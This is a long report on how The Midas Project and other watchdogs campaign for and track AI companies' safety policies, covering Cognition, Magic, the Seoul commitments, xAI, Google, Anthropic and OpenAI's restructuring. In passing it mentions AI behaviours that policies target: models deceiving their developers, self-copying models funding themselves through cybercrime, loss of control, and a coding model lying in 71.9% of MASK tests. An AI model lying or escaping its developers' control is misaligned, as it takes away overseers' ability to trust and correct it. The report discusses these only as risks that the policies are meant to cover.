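Cognition published its first *Acceptable Use Policy* on 4 September 2024, according to the policy's changelog, just under twelve weeks after the launch. Johnston told donors that the policy was a response to the campaign, but he did not claim it as a win. He said the campaign had not yet been strong enough, and he listed its "weak track record" among the best arguments against funding his group.

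Cognition's acceptable use policy forbids customers to use its products to create malware, run phishing scams, spy on people or build a competing product. It also forbids them to let the software make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on individuals. Cognition may monitor how people use its products, suspend those who break the rules and report them to the authorities. It encourages customers to have humans review the code but doesn't require it.

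A frontier safety policy is a set of rules for the company itself. Suppose a criminal tries to use Devin to break into a hospital's network. The acceptable use policy forbids this, and Cognition may close the account if it notices. Under a frontier safety policy, Cognition would have measured before release how much Devin could help with such an attack. If the result exceeded a limit set in advance, Cognition would have had to add safeguards or withhold Devin.

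The first approach relies on criminals obeying the rules or getting caught. It also does little about harm that no customer intended, such as damage an agent does to a system while trying to finish an ordinary task.

METR lists nine elements that are common in frontier safety policies. Cognition's document contains at most weak versions of two of them. It lets Cognition suspend accounts, which is somewhat like the safeguards that companies place around a released model, and it says how Cognition will announce changes. The other seven are missing, including the tests, the limits and any condition under which Cognition would stop releasing or developing something. The document therefore did not meet even part of what the campaign asked for, unless any text that mentions safety counts.

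It may not have been a response to the campaign either. Cognition's *Privacy policy* is also dated 4 September 2024, and the next day Cognition announced an update to Devin with better support for the security requirements of large businesses. Rival companies have such documents too, such as Anysphere's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers everyone who uses its coding tool, Cursor. This looks like a start-up preparing its legal paperwork so that it could sell to bigger customers. The campaign may have sped this up, but Johnston's only evidence of a connection was the order of events.

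### Magic published a policy without a campaign

At about the same time, another coding start-up, Magic, published roughly what The Midas Project wanted from Cognition. Magic builds models that can take in very large amounts of code at once, and it had recently shown a prototype that could handle 5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). By 6 July 2024 it had released an "AGI Readiness Policy" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things a human can). Clark compared the policy to those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

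Magic named four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that can survive and copy themselves without human help, and possibly biological weapons. For each, it described a level of ability that would call for strong safeguards. One of its examples for cyberattacks is a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find unknown security flaws or break critical infrastructure. For self-copying, it described a model that could pay for its own operation through cybercrime and use the proceeds to make more copies of itself.

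METR found seven of its nine common elements in Magic's policy. It found no plan to make sure that tests bring out everything a model can do, and no conditions for halting a release. The second omission is strange, since Magic included conditions for halting development.

The policy also required little of Magic at first. Magic promised to have its full set of evaluations ready, and to have run the first of them, by the time it deployed a model that exceeded the current frontier in coding. Until then, it mainly had to compare its models with others on benchmarks. A start-up that is still behind the leaders can make this promise with little immediate work or expense, which fits Johnston's cost rule. If it never catches up, it may never have to run the tests. Clark praised Magic but pointed out that such policies only cover dangers that somebody has already thought of.

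There is no sign that anyone had campaigned for Magic's policy. Clark credited METR with advising Magic and mentioned no outside pressure, and The Midas Project did not name Magic in its launch post or in its list of achievements for donors. Magic could in principle have seen the campaign against Cognition and acted before it became a target. But at most 23 days passed between the campaign's launch and Clark's newsletter, which is not much time to write a policy with expert advice, and the campaign exerted little visible pressure.

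Magic's own plans are a likelier explanation. Its founder, Eric Steinberger, started the company because he had come to think AGI was closer than he'd believed, and he thought Magic needed to train its own large models, according to Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. A founder who expects to build AGI has an obvious reason to write down what he will do if he succeeds. Cognition relied on other companies' models and could see testing them for severe risks as those companies' responsibility.

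The comparison with Magic helps The Midas Project by showing that a coding start-up could feasibly do what the group asked. But it also shows that a company can do so without a campaign. If the group had targeted Magic first, Magic's policy would have looked like an early victory.

### Cognition's safety record by late 2026

Cognition does not appear to have published a frontier safety policy since. METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with such a policy includes Magic but not Cognition. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown" in its *Devin* entry. That entry was written after the acceptable use policy came out, since it mentions OpenAI's o1, a model from September 2024.

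On 1 September 2026 the menu on Cognition's home page listed careers, research, a blog, a product demonstration and Devin, but nothing on safety. The company's blog had 60 posts that spring, with categories for product updates, research and customer stories, but none for safety. Cognition could run safety tests privately, or report them in the announcement of a particular model, but outsiders have no general policy to hold it to.

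The company has published more about security. Its documentation explains how long it keeps customers' data and how paying customers can stop it from training on their data. UA.News reported that when the company released Devin Bots in November 2026, it described limits on what the bots can do. The bots run on separate cloud computers, without access to the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. Administrators choose which code and tools each bot can reach, and teams can decide which changes a human must review.

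These controls are more useful than the acceptable use policy because they restrict the agent as well as its user. But they mostly protect customers from Devin, and they reveal little about how far Devin could help a customer harm someone else. That question has become more pressing because Devin Bots can oversee projects for days or weeks, and Cognition says the Brazilian bank Itaú automatically fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities with Devin. An agent often has to understand a flaw to repair it, and an attacker could use the same understanding.

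The Midas Project does not seem to have declared the campaign won, lost or closed. In June 2024 Johnston said the group planned to keep up its campaigns until it had won them. By March 2026 the group's home page no longer listed Cognition among its initiatives, and most of the initiatives it did list concerned OpenAI or the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in the group's Model Republic, likewise describes the group's monitoring as covering "the major AI companies".

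The group most likely let the campaign lapse as it moved on to larger companies. That may have been sensible for a group with one full-time employee, especially if the critic was right about which companies mattered. But it didn't help build the reputation that the first campaign was supposed to give the group, since Cognition never answered the emails or published the policy, and kept growing.

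## How do the trackers of company safety promises work, and what did they find?

After Cognition, The Midas Project turned to larger companies, most of which had already made public promises by signing the Seoul commitments. The group could therefore skip the hard work of winning pledges and check whether companies kept them, much as animal groups now check on overdue egg pledges.

In the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, one observer called the promises the companies had just signed more real than almost any other kind. But the observer complained that people paid almost no attention to what companies wrote in their safety policies or whether they followed them. People mostly noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety plans and that other companies didn't.

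The Midas Project runs two trackers. It uses the Seoul Tracker to grade the companies that signed safety promises in Seoul, and Watchtower, a public dashboard, to record when companies change or break their safety policies.

### The text that companies signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine of the original sixteen signatories were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. METR counts four companies that joined later. The UK government added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the promise fell due.

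AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text of the commitments. Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks", or frontier safety policy, by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The signatories also agreed to eight numbered paragraphs. An outsider can check some of them by reading a company's policy, but others depend on what the company does afterwards.

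| Paragraph | What the company promises | What an outsider can check in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Only whether the company plans to |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether models cross them | The thresholds, but not the checking |
| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds | Yes |
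| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold | The procedure, but not whether the company would follow it |
| V | Keep improving its ability to do all this | Very little |
| VI | Keep to paragraphs I–V and assign staff and resources | Very little |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the promises | Partly |
| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing its risks | Yes |

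Most of the substance is in paragraphs II and IV. Companies agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, to give examples of intolerable situations, and to define the thresholds clearly enough to tell whether a model has crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't bring the risk back below the threshold.

The promises also give companies some discretion. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They may change their approach if they publish their reasons. The promises cover only frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company whose best model lags behind can argue that little of the text applies to it yet.

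### The grades of February 2025

Johnston put the Seoul Tracker online on the first day of the Paris summit. In a press release nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that Anthropic had earned the highest grade, a B−. Six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise.

According to Johnston, the grades reflected the quality of the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as carried out. This is separate from whether a company had covered every component, which six apparently had. None of those six got higher than a B−.

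The Fs probably went to the companies with no policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from early 2025, includes ten of the original signatories: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It leaves out six, which is also the number of Fs. If those six got the Fs, the other four companies that fell short had each published a policy that left out part of what they had promised. Meta and xAI would be among those four.

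Anthropic's B− can mostly be traced to the Seoul text. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and a second version in October 2024, so it easily met the deadline. For paragraph II, it had set thresholds for models that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and for models that do AI research by themselves. For paragraph III, it had said it would add security measures and limits on use when a model crossed a threshold. For paragraph IV, it had promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place.

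The Midas Project credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing specific dangers, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. But it found every company's thresholds vague and incomplete, so even the best policy fell well short of an A. The group did not announce scores for individual paragraphs, and giving a B− rather than a B or a C to a policy that covers the main dangers, but too vaguely, is a matter of judgement.

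xAI's shortcoming is easier to see. In a draft policy from February, xAI (2025) listed a test of practical virology skills on which expert virologists score 22.1% on average. In the column for its own threshold, it had written "X%", with 15% as an example. It said it would choose the tests and set the limits in a future version. It did describe safeguards, such as training its model, Grok, to refuse harmful requests and filtering what goes in and out. But until xAI replaced the X with a number, a model could score 10% or 40% on the virology test without crossing any threshold, which is exactly what paragraph II was meant to prevent.

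Johnston called the grades "one opinionated take" and told readers not to take them too seriously. He had hoped that companies would compete on safety, or at least that lawmakers could treat their policies as experiments and pick the best ideas. But he concluded that there was little urgency, and that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were while still claiming to manage the risks.

The tracker reached people outside the AI safety field. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, cites it in a passage on the Seoul commitments.

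At the launch, Johnston said he would keep the tracker updated for the foreseeable future. It isn't clear that he has, and the February 2025 grades are now badly out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. xAI has replaced its draft three times. The original B− and xAI's failing grade therefore apply to documents that the companies no longer use.

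### How Watchtower works

The Midas Project uses its Watchtower dashboard to record changes to the safety policies of major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with what it considers violations. It also publishes a longer analysis of each case.

To show that a company has changed a promise, the group needs an earlier copy of the page to compare with the current one, because later visitors can't see that a sentence was deleted. To show that a company has broken a promise, the group compares the policy with what the company published about a particular model, usually in a model card or system card (a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks). It sometimes also asks the company questions.

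The group gets its findings to journalists by posting them on X, sending out press releases and writing about them in Model Republic. Reporters can check the findings against the company's own documents, which makes these stories easier to verify than a leak.

Watchtower was still in use in the spring of 2026. After 20 March, Model Republic described the dashboard in the present tense and linked to analyses of cases from the previous month.

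### Anthropic's missing commitments

In March 2025, The Midas Project reported that Anthropic had removed a set of promises from its website. Anthropic and other companies had made these promises to the Biden White House in July 2023, agreeing to test their systems before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), the missing text included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. Other commitments, on AI-generated sexual images, remained on the site.

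The page, formerly called "Tracking Voluntary Commitments", was now part of Anthropic's Transparency Hub. The change came soon after President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, while several technology companies were retreating from diversity programmes, so it was natural to suspect that Anthropic was adjusting to the new government.

Jack Clark replied in the thread on X that the removal was not a change in substance, that Anthropic still followed the White House commitments, and that the company was working on a fix. Anthropic did fix the page, and the version of the hub updated on 28 August 2025 lists the White House commitments fourth of eight.

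The Midas Project was right that the text had gone, and Anthropic accepted this. But comparing two web pages can't show whether the company meant to drop the promises. Clark's explanation is plausible, since Anthropic was reorganising the page and later restored the list, although a company that had hoped nobody would notice would say the same thing.

The restored list contains the promise but gives little detail about how Anthropic keeps it. Elsewhere in the August version, Anthropic linked its practices mainly to other agreements, such as a G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. By July 2026, Anthropic offered archived copies of the hub for each half-year since January 2025. Readers can use these to look for some changes, but copies made six months apart won't show that a sentence was removed in March and restored in May.

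### xAI's missed deadline

In its February draft, xAI said it would publish a finished policy by 10 May 2025. On 14 May, Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, citing The Midas Project, that the company had missed the deadline. A missed deadline is the simplest thing for a tracker to find because nobody has to judge the quality of a policy.

xAI kept releasing models in the meantime. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, as it had done with earlier versions. Fortune pointed out that the company had promised in Seoul to be open about what its models can do and how it assesses their risks. Its owner, Elon Musk, has called AI an existential threat for more than a decade.

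The finished Risk Management Framework from xAI (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul commitments' deadline and a little over three months after xAI's own. Model Republic confuses the two deadlines when it describes the policy as six months past xAI's "self-imposed deadline".

xAI's new policy covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and unlike the earlier version, it contained numbers. For loss of control, it required a system to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK before release. MASK tests whether a model will say things it believes to be false when a prompt gives it a reason to.

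Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a new coding model, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman runs by himself, was the first watchdog to catch this. He rates companies on several aspects of their safety practices, so a company can do badly for neglecting a precaution it never promised to take. The Midas Project's Seoul Tracker measures companies against safety promises they signed, and leaves out companies that never signed, such as Cognition. When Stein-Perlman launched his site, readers of *Introducing AI Lab Watch* suggested more things to track, such as whether companies let the British government's AI institute test their models before release.

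In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman argued that the policy would reduce risk very little. He thought MASK had almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful model works against its developers' intentions. A limit of one lie in two is also very lenient by ordinary standards.

He added the finding about Grok Code Fast 1 in a coda to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. xAI had not acknowledged breaking its policy, but it had argued in the model card that the release was safe. It said the model had weaker dual-use capabilities (skills useful for both harmless and harmful purposes) than Grok 4. It also said the MASK results were not a serious concern because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant.

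The second reason has some merit, since a programmer may not care much whether a coding tool would defend a false claim about politics. But a week earlier, xAI had set its condition for "system deployment" without an exception for coding models. Stein-Perlman and Model Republic also question whether coding is a safer use. A coding agent takes actions on a computer with little supervision, which seems to make loss of control more likely.

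The breach shows that xAI would not hold back a minor product to respect a limit it had just chosen for itself. It doesn't show that the model was dangerous, particularly if Stein-Perlman is right that MASK measures the wrong thing. Stein-Perlman found the breach by reading two documents that xAI had published on its website.

The story took a few weeks to reach the press. In the week that California's governor signed SB 53, The Information reported the violation, credited AI Lab Watch with pointing it out, and quoted Stein-Perlman's complaint that xAI was breaking its policy "quietly". He had earlier written that xAI had not replied to his criticism of the policy. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK result of 49%, just inside the limit. (Model Republic calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison only makes sense if it means dishonesty.)

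On 30 December 2025, xAI replaced the policy with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, written to comply with SB 53 (xAI, 2025). A later version took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026). AI Lab Watch was active in the autumn of 2025, but it is uncertain whether Stein-Perlman still updates the ratings.

### Google's faster model and Anthropic's second policy

In early 2026, The Midas Project reported four cases in which it thought a company had put a product launch ahead of its safety policy. Model Republic sorts the cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed its rules. It says xAI ignored its rules with its coding model, and it classes two cases as evasion. One of those two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and led to a formal allegation under SB 53.

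The other concerned Google. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised in its policy to run new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

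The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any safety evaluations for Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said Google had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after releasing Deep Think, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project concluded that Deep Think had probably been running on this new model all along, and that users had therefore had access to it for a week before Google announced it.

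The group's conclusion that Google had changed the underlying model is a reasonable guess, but the higher score doesn't prove it, because a model can also do much better on a reasoning test when it gets more time to think. The group didn't need to show that the model had changed, since Google's promise also covers a large increase in performance on the same model, and going from 31.1% to 84.6% is hard to call anything else. If Google did run new tests, as it says, it may well have complied with the wording of its policy. But outsiders didn't have the results, which the Seoul commitments ask companies to be open about.

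Anthropic, for example, changed the rules shortly before SB 53 took effect by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy that The Midas Project had graded. SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow the new document, while the older policy remains voluntary. The Midas Project complains that Anthropic can therefore legally break its detailed promises, and that the binding document contains risk levels but no binding safeguards.

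Anthropic describes the compliance framework as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. It says the document explains how the company assesses dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and sabotage by AI systems, and how it approaches safeguards. It presents the voluntary policy as its view of best practice, which may go beyond what the law requires. Keeping the two separate is defensible, because a company that can be fined for missing a target will set lower targets. But this comes close to conceding The Midas Project's point about which promises count.

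### Escape clauses

A company can avoid breaking its policy by writing exceptions into it. In the policy it published just before the Paris summit, Meta said it would let only a small number of experts access the models it considers most dangerous, and would protect those models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". One critic mocked the clause for letting Meta promise anything without having to deliver it.

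The clause matters because Meta decides what is commercially practicable. If protecting a model against a hostile government's hackers would cost $500 million, Meta could decide that this was not commercially practicable, leave the model less well protected, and still say it had followed its policy. An outsider could not object without knowing Meta's costs, security and reasoning.

The Seoul text is stricter. It lets companies publish less about what they do to protect commercial secrets, but it does not let them leave out a safeguard because of cost and deploy the model anyway. On a plain reading, a company whose policy has a clause allowing that has not fully made the promise the policy was supposed to contain.

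Google included a different kind of exception. It wrote that some safeguards do little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. This argument has merit, because the public is hardly any safer if one company withholds a dangerous capability and four competitors sell it. But if every company waits for the others, none has to act, and the Seoul commitments were an attempt to get sixteen companies to start together.

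Anthropic also loosened its commitments in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if it could not meet its own safety standards. The change came in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index said several other companies had loosened similar promises, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

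Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said a strict rule had created enormous pressure to conclude that a model had not reached a dangerous level, because concluding otherwise would have meant a commercially ruinous delay. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Still, it is a serious problem for anyone outside the company who hopes to enforce such policies, because the company runs and interprets the tests, and stricter consequences give it more to gain from a reassuring result.

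GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is more favourable to the rewrite than The Midas Project is. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, although it worries that others will use the change as an excuse. The two groups differ partly because The Midas Project treats a promise as a constraint that the public can hold a company to, and Anthropic has removed one. GovAI also treats a promise as information about what the company will do, and the new version may be more accurate.

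Trackers need to be careful about how they list failures, for the reason Johnston gave when he criticised Control AI's adverts. Anthropic announced its change in a new version of the policy, while xAI broke a limit and explained it away in a model card. If trackers list both simply as failures, companies learn that they gain nothing by being honest about a broken promise. After 2025, a company that wants a clean record on Watchtower has a reason to write a short policy with a few easy limits.

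Model Republic acknowledges this problem. It argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework was easy to pass. It would prefer rules written outside the companies, as in accounting, where an independent board sets the standards under a federal regulator. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks technologists should lead because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers to define good standards. An expert body outside the companies could satisfy both positions by writing the standards, but no such body exists yet for AI.

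### How much weight can a grade bear?

The Seoul Tracker grades depend heavily on what companies wrote, since there was little other evidence in February 2025. Their later conduct often mattered more. In April, two months after the deadline, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was forthcoming, but it had said the same a week earlier. OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Both companies had frontier safety policies, but someone who read only those policies would not have learned of either lapse.

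The grades also come from a group, The Midas Project, that campaigns against some of the companies it grades. That doesn't make the grades wrong, and the group does not seem to have been protecting a favourite, since it gave Anthropic the highest grade and still went on to criticise it regularly. But a reader who disagrees with a letter grade has trouble saying exactly what they disagree with.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, uses a more transparent method. It scores sixteen companies with a detailed rubric based on the eight promises that briefly disappeared from Anthropic's web page. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy a model, was only 17%. Because each score belongs to a particular promise, a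 company can dispute one item without rejecting the whole assessment.

Even this method has the trackers' main limitation, because Wang and colleagues scored what companies had publicly disclosed. A company would get a high mark for describing excellent security even if it neglected that security in practice, and a low mark if it guarded its model weights well but said nothing about how.

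## What did the petitions, open letters and adverts ask for?

Trackers were of little use against the biggest change OpenAI was planning, a corporate restructuring, because the company had not published the full terms. The Midas Project could only ask about the restructuring in letters and reports aimed at the company and the public. The group had been making public demands of OpenAI since around the time of its own launch.

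### The 2024 petition against OpenAI

In its late-2024 appeal to donors, The Midas Project said it had co-led a petition over OpenAI's gradual abandonment of its safety and nonprofit mission, but it did not name the petition or its partners. The most likely match is *OpenAI: Stop Cutting Corners and Deprioritizing Safety*, which appeared on Change.org on 21 May 2024, three weeks before the group launched. The match is uncertain because The Midas Project's name isn't on the page. The page shows the figure 84, presumably the number of signatures, but more people may have signed on the organisers' separate website.

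The petition listed eight things OpenAI might do:

- appoint a nonprofit board made up mostly of leaders in AI safety and civil society
- shield that board from the financial incentives of the for-profit business
- give outside auditors early access to its models
- expand its safety and ethics teams and let them veto products
- publish a more detailed and more binding frontier safety policy
- release former employees from promises not to criticise the company
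- accept more government scrutiny and stop lobbying to weaken regulation
- accept legal liability for harm its products cause

The organisers set no deadline, and they said the measures "may include, but are not limited to" these eight, so OpenAI could not know which of them would end the criticism. Some also demanded far more of OpenAI than others. They ranged from releasing former employees from a promise, which takes one letter, to a veto for safety staff, which would give them control over every launch. By Johnston's cost rule, a campaign for the release alone might succeed, but one for the whole list would have little chance.

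Unlike a typical campaign target, OpenAI could not have ended the campaign by itself, because the organisers also called on lawmakers, government agencies, the media and the public to act. The company does not appear to have replied. In June The Midas Project described its work on OpenAI as smaller than its campaign against Cognition, which is consistent with the petition having 84 names.

### Political deepfakes

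The group's next joint appeal was about deepfakes, which are convincing AI-generated images, audio or video of real people, and had little to do with frontier models. In August 2024 Accountable Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns against large technology companies, led 40 groups in writing to the chief executives of Meta, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and X. The Midas Project told donors it had cosigned the campaign, but its name is not among the 40 on Accountable Tech's *No Deepfakes for Democracy Letter*. The group may have joined later, since Accountable Tech (2024) launched the campaign's website only in early October.

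The signatories asked each company to detect and prohibit deceptive deepfakes of candidates, election officials and voting before the American presidential election in November. They also asked for labels on all political AI content, similar protection for other countries voting that year, and information for researchers and journalists on how deepfakes spread and what the companies did about them.

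This appeal is the most similar to an egg campaign. The groups made the same demands of several competitors, set a date, and asked for things that each company could do by itself. Outsiders could partly check compliance by looking for unlabelled deepfakes. But the companies had about three months, while food companies usually get years, and deceptive videos are harder to recognise than cages. The groups wanted to allow satire that viewers easily recognise as manipulated, but one of their examples of a dangerous deepfake was a video with AI-generated audio of Kamala Harris, shared by Elon Musk, that some people regarded as a parody.

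Common Dreams reported that 20 technology companies, including Meta and YouTube's owner Google, had already signed an accord against election deepfakes. So for at least two of the targets, the letter's demands mainly added specific steps and a deadline to a general promise.

None of the five companies seems to have answered publicly. On 18 October, Juarez (2024) wrote in *The Rising Threat of Deepfakes*, for Accountable Tech, that many technology companies had been slow to act and that more than ten viral deepfakes about the election had reached over 140 million viewers since January. The 140 million figure measures exposure, not how many viewers were fooled. Juarez criticised the industry as a whole without saying which of the five had done more, so a company that moved early got no credit, and this part of the campaign could not start the race to the top that Johnston wanted.

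### Who could stop the restructuring?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary with a legal duty to the nonprofit's mission and a limit on investors' returns of at most 100 times their investment. In December 2024 it announced it would turn this subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. Critics thought the nonprofit would lose control, but in May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control.

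The attorneys general of California, where the company is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, supervise charities and could have gone to court to block this plan. So Johnston made an online tool that let people write to them. He didn't expect them to stop the restructuring, but he thought scrutiny could significantly change its terms. He had found almost no earlier examples of the public writing to attorneys general in this way, and thought many polite, thoughtful letters might have some influence.

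*List of petitions against OpenAI's for-profit move* names six sources of letters and legal filings between September 2024 and April 2025, including the consumer group Public Citizen, a coalition of Californian nonprofits and OpenAI's competitor Meta. In *Not for Private Gain* (2025), legal experts, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees urged the two attorneys general to oppose the transfer of control to a for-profit company.

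OpenAI's replies show that it took questions from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, most seriously. After the April letter became public, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a brief statement from the company that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI, and that the nonprofit would grow along with the business. When the Californian coalition petitioned Bonta, the company sent him a formal answer, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), in which it accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. It also gave Bonta details that it had left out of the press statement, including, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, that the nonprofit's board would be able to fire the new corporation's directors.

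### How the OpenAI Files were put together

On 18 June 2025 The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, another watchdog, published a website setting out their case against OpenAI. Field reported in The Verge article *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* that Johnston had been collecting public information about the company for about a year and had spent the last month turning it into a report. The site had more than 50 pages and 10,000 words.

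The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files* (2025) sorts this material under four headings: the restructuring, the integrity of chief executive Sam Altman, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Under each, the groups summarise their findings and give dated quotations with links to the originals. They also compare old promises with new plans. For example, they set OpenAI's 2019 statement that it had designed its for-profit business to put the mission ahead of returns for investors beside its December 2024 description of a corporation that would balance the two.

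Nearly all of this was already public. Vox had reported in May 2024 that departing employees could lose their vested equity, often worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The Atlantic had reported the doubts about Altman from two former leaders of the company, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, a month before the Files appeared. The Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), called the report an investigation based on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. Readers could take this to mean that the groups had interviewed dozens of people, but the testimony on the site's main page comes from news articles and social media. NASCUS's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Oversight in the Race to AGI* describes the report more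 accurately as an "archival project".

The groups mostly added interpretation. They drew a chart of OpenAI's corporate structure, which Field called their best guess. They also argued that the nonprofit could keep formal control and still lose some of the authority it needed to hold the company to its mission. This reading of the announced plans was useful because OpenAI had promised that the nonprofit would stay in control without specifying what control would mean.

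A collection like this lets a journalist or a state lawyer follow ten years of promises in an afternoon. But the groups set out to collect concerns, so readers learn little about employees who were happy at OpenAI or promises the company kept. Several articles about the same event, such as the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023, can also look like more independent evidence than they are.

The groups anticipated a suspicion that The Midas Project had faced at its launch by stating that they had received no money or help from Musk, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft or any other competitor of OpenAI.

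They called on OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first, accept stronger oversight of its past commitments, and vet its leaders carefully for integrity and conflicts of interest. The Files had no signatures and no deadline, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply. The Decoder's *New platform calls for more transparency in OpenAI's AI development* (2025) reported that the groups wanted to start a public discussion. The format suits that aim because, although OpenAI could keep the profit caps, it would struggle to make its leaders more honest by a set date.

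The Files are also hard to reconcile with Johnston's view that campaigners should reward partial progress. A month earlier, OpenAI had said publicly that it would drop its plan to remove the nonprofit from control. The groups gave it no credit, writing that OpenAI "claims to have reversed course". They had a decent reason, since OpenAI had not yet given the details and praise might have reduced the pressure to do so.

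### Seven questions for OpenAI

The open letter of 4 August 2025 went to OpenAI itself. The Midas Project organised it with EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 philanthropic, labour and nonprofit organisations, and the people who led the writing of *Not for Private Gain*. Encode (2025), the youth-led advocacy group where one of those writers worked, announced more than 100 signatories, including nine former OpenAI team members and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Oliver Hart. The Midas Project later put the total at more than 10,000.

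The signatories called themselves the legal beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission. Al-Sibai reported in *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind* that they complained the company was making a deal on humanity's behalf without letting anyone see the contract. The organisers announced no deadline, but the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, which effectively served as one. By then the public record contained answers to some of their seven questions.

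| What the signatories asked | Answered by the closing? |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI still have a legal duty to put its mission first? | Partly. The new corporation's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security, but elsewhere they must balance it against other interests |
| Will the nonprofit lose its power? | Mostly. It appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them |
| Could members of the nonprofit's board profit from the deal? | No clear answer |
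| Will the caps on investors' profits remain? | Yes. OpenAI removed them |
| Will OpenAI commercialise AGI? | Partly. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now run to 2032 and include models built after AGI |
| Will OpenAI keep to its charter, including its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to AGI? | No clear answer |
| Will it publish the operating agreement between the nonprofit and the business? | Apparently not |

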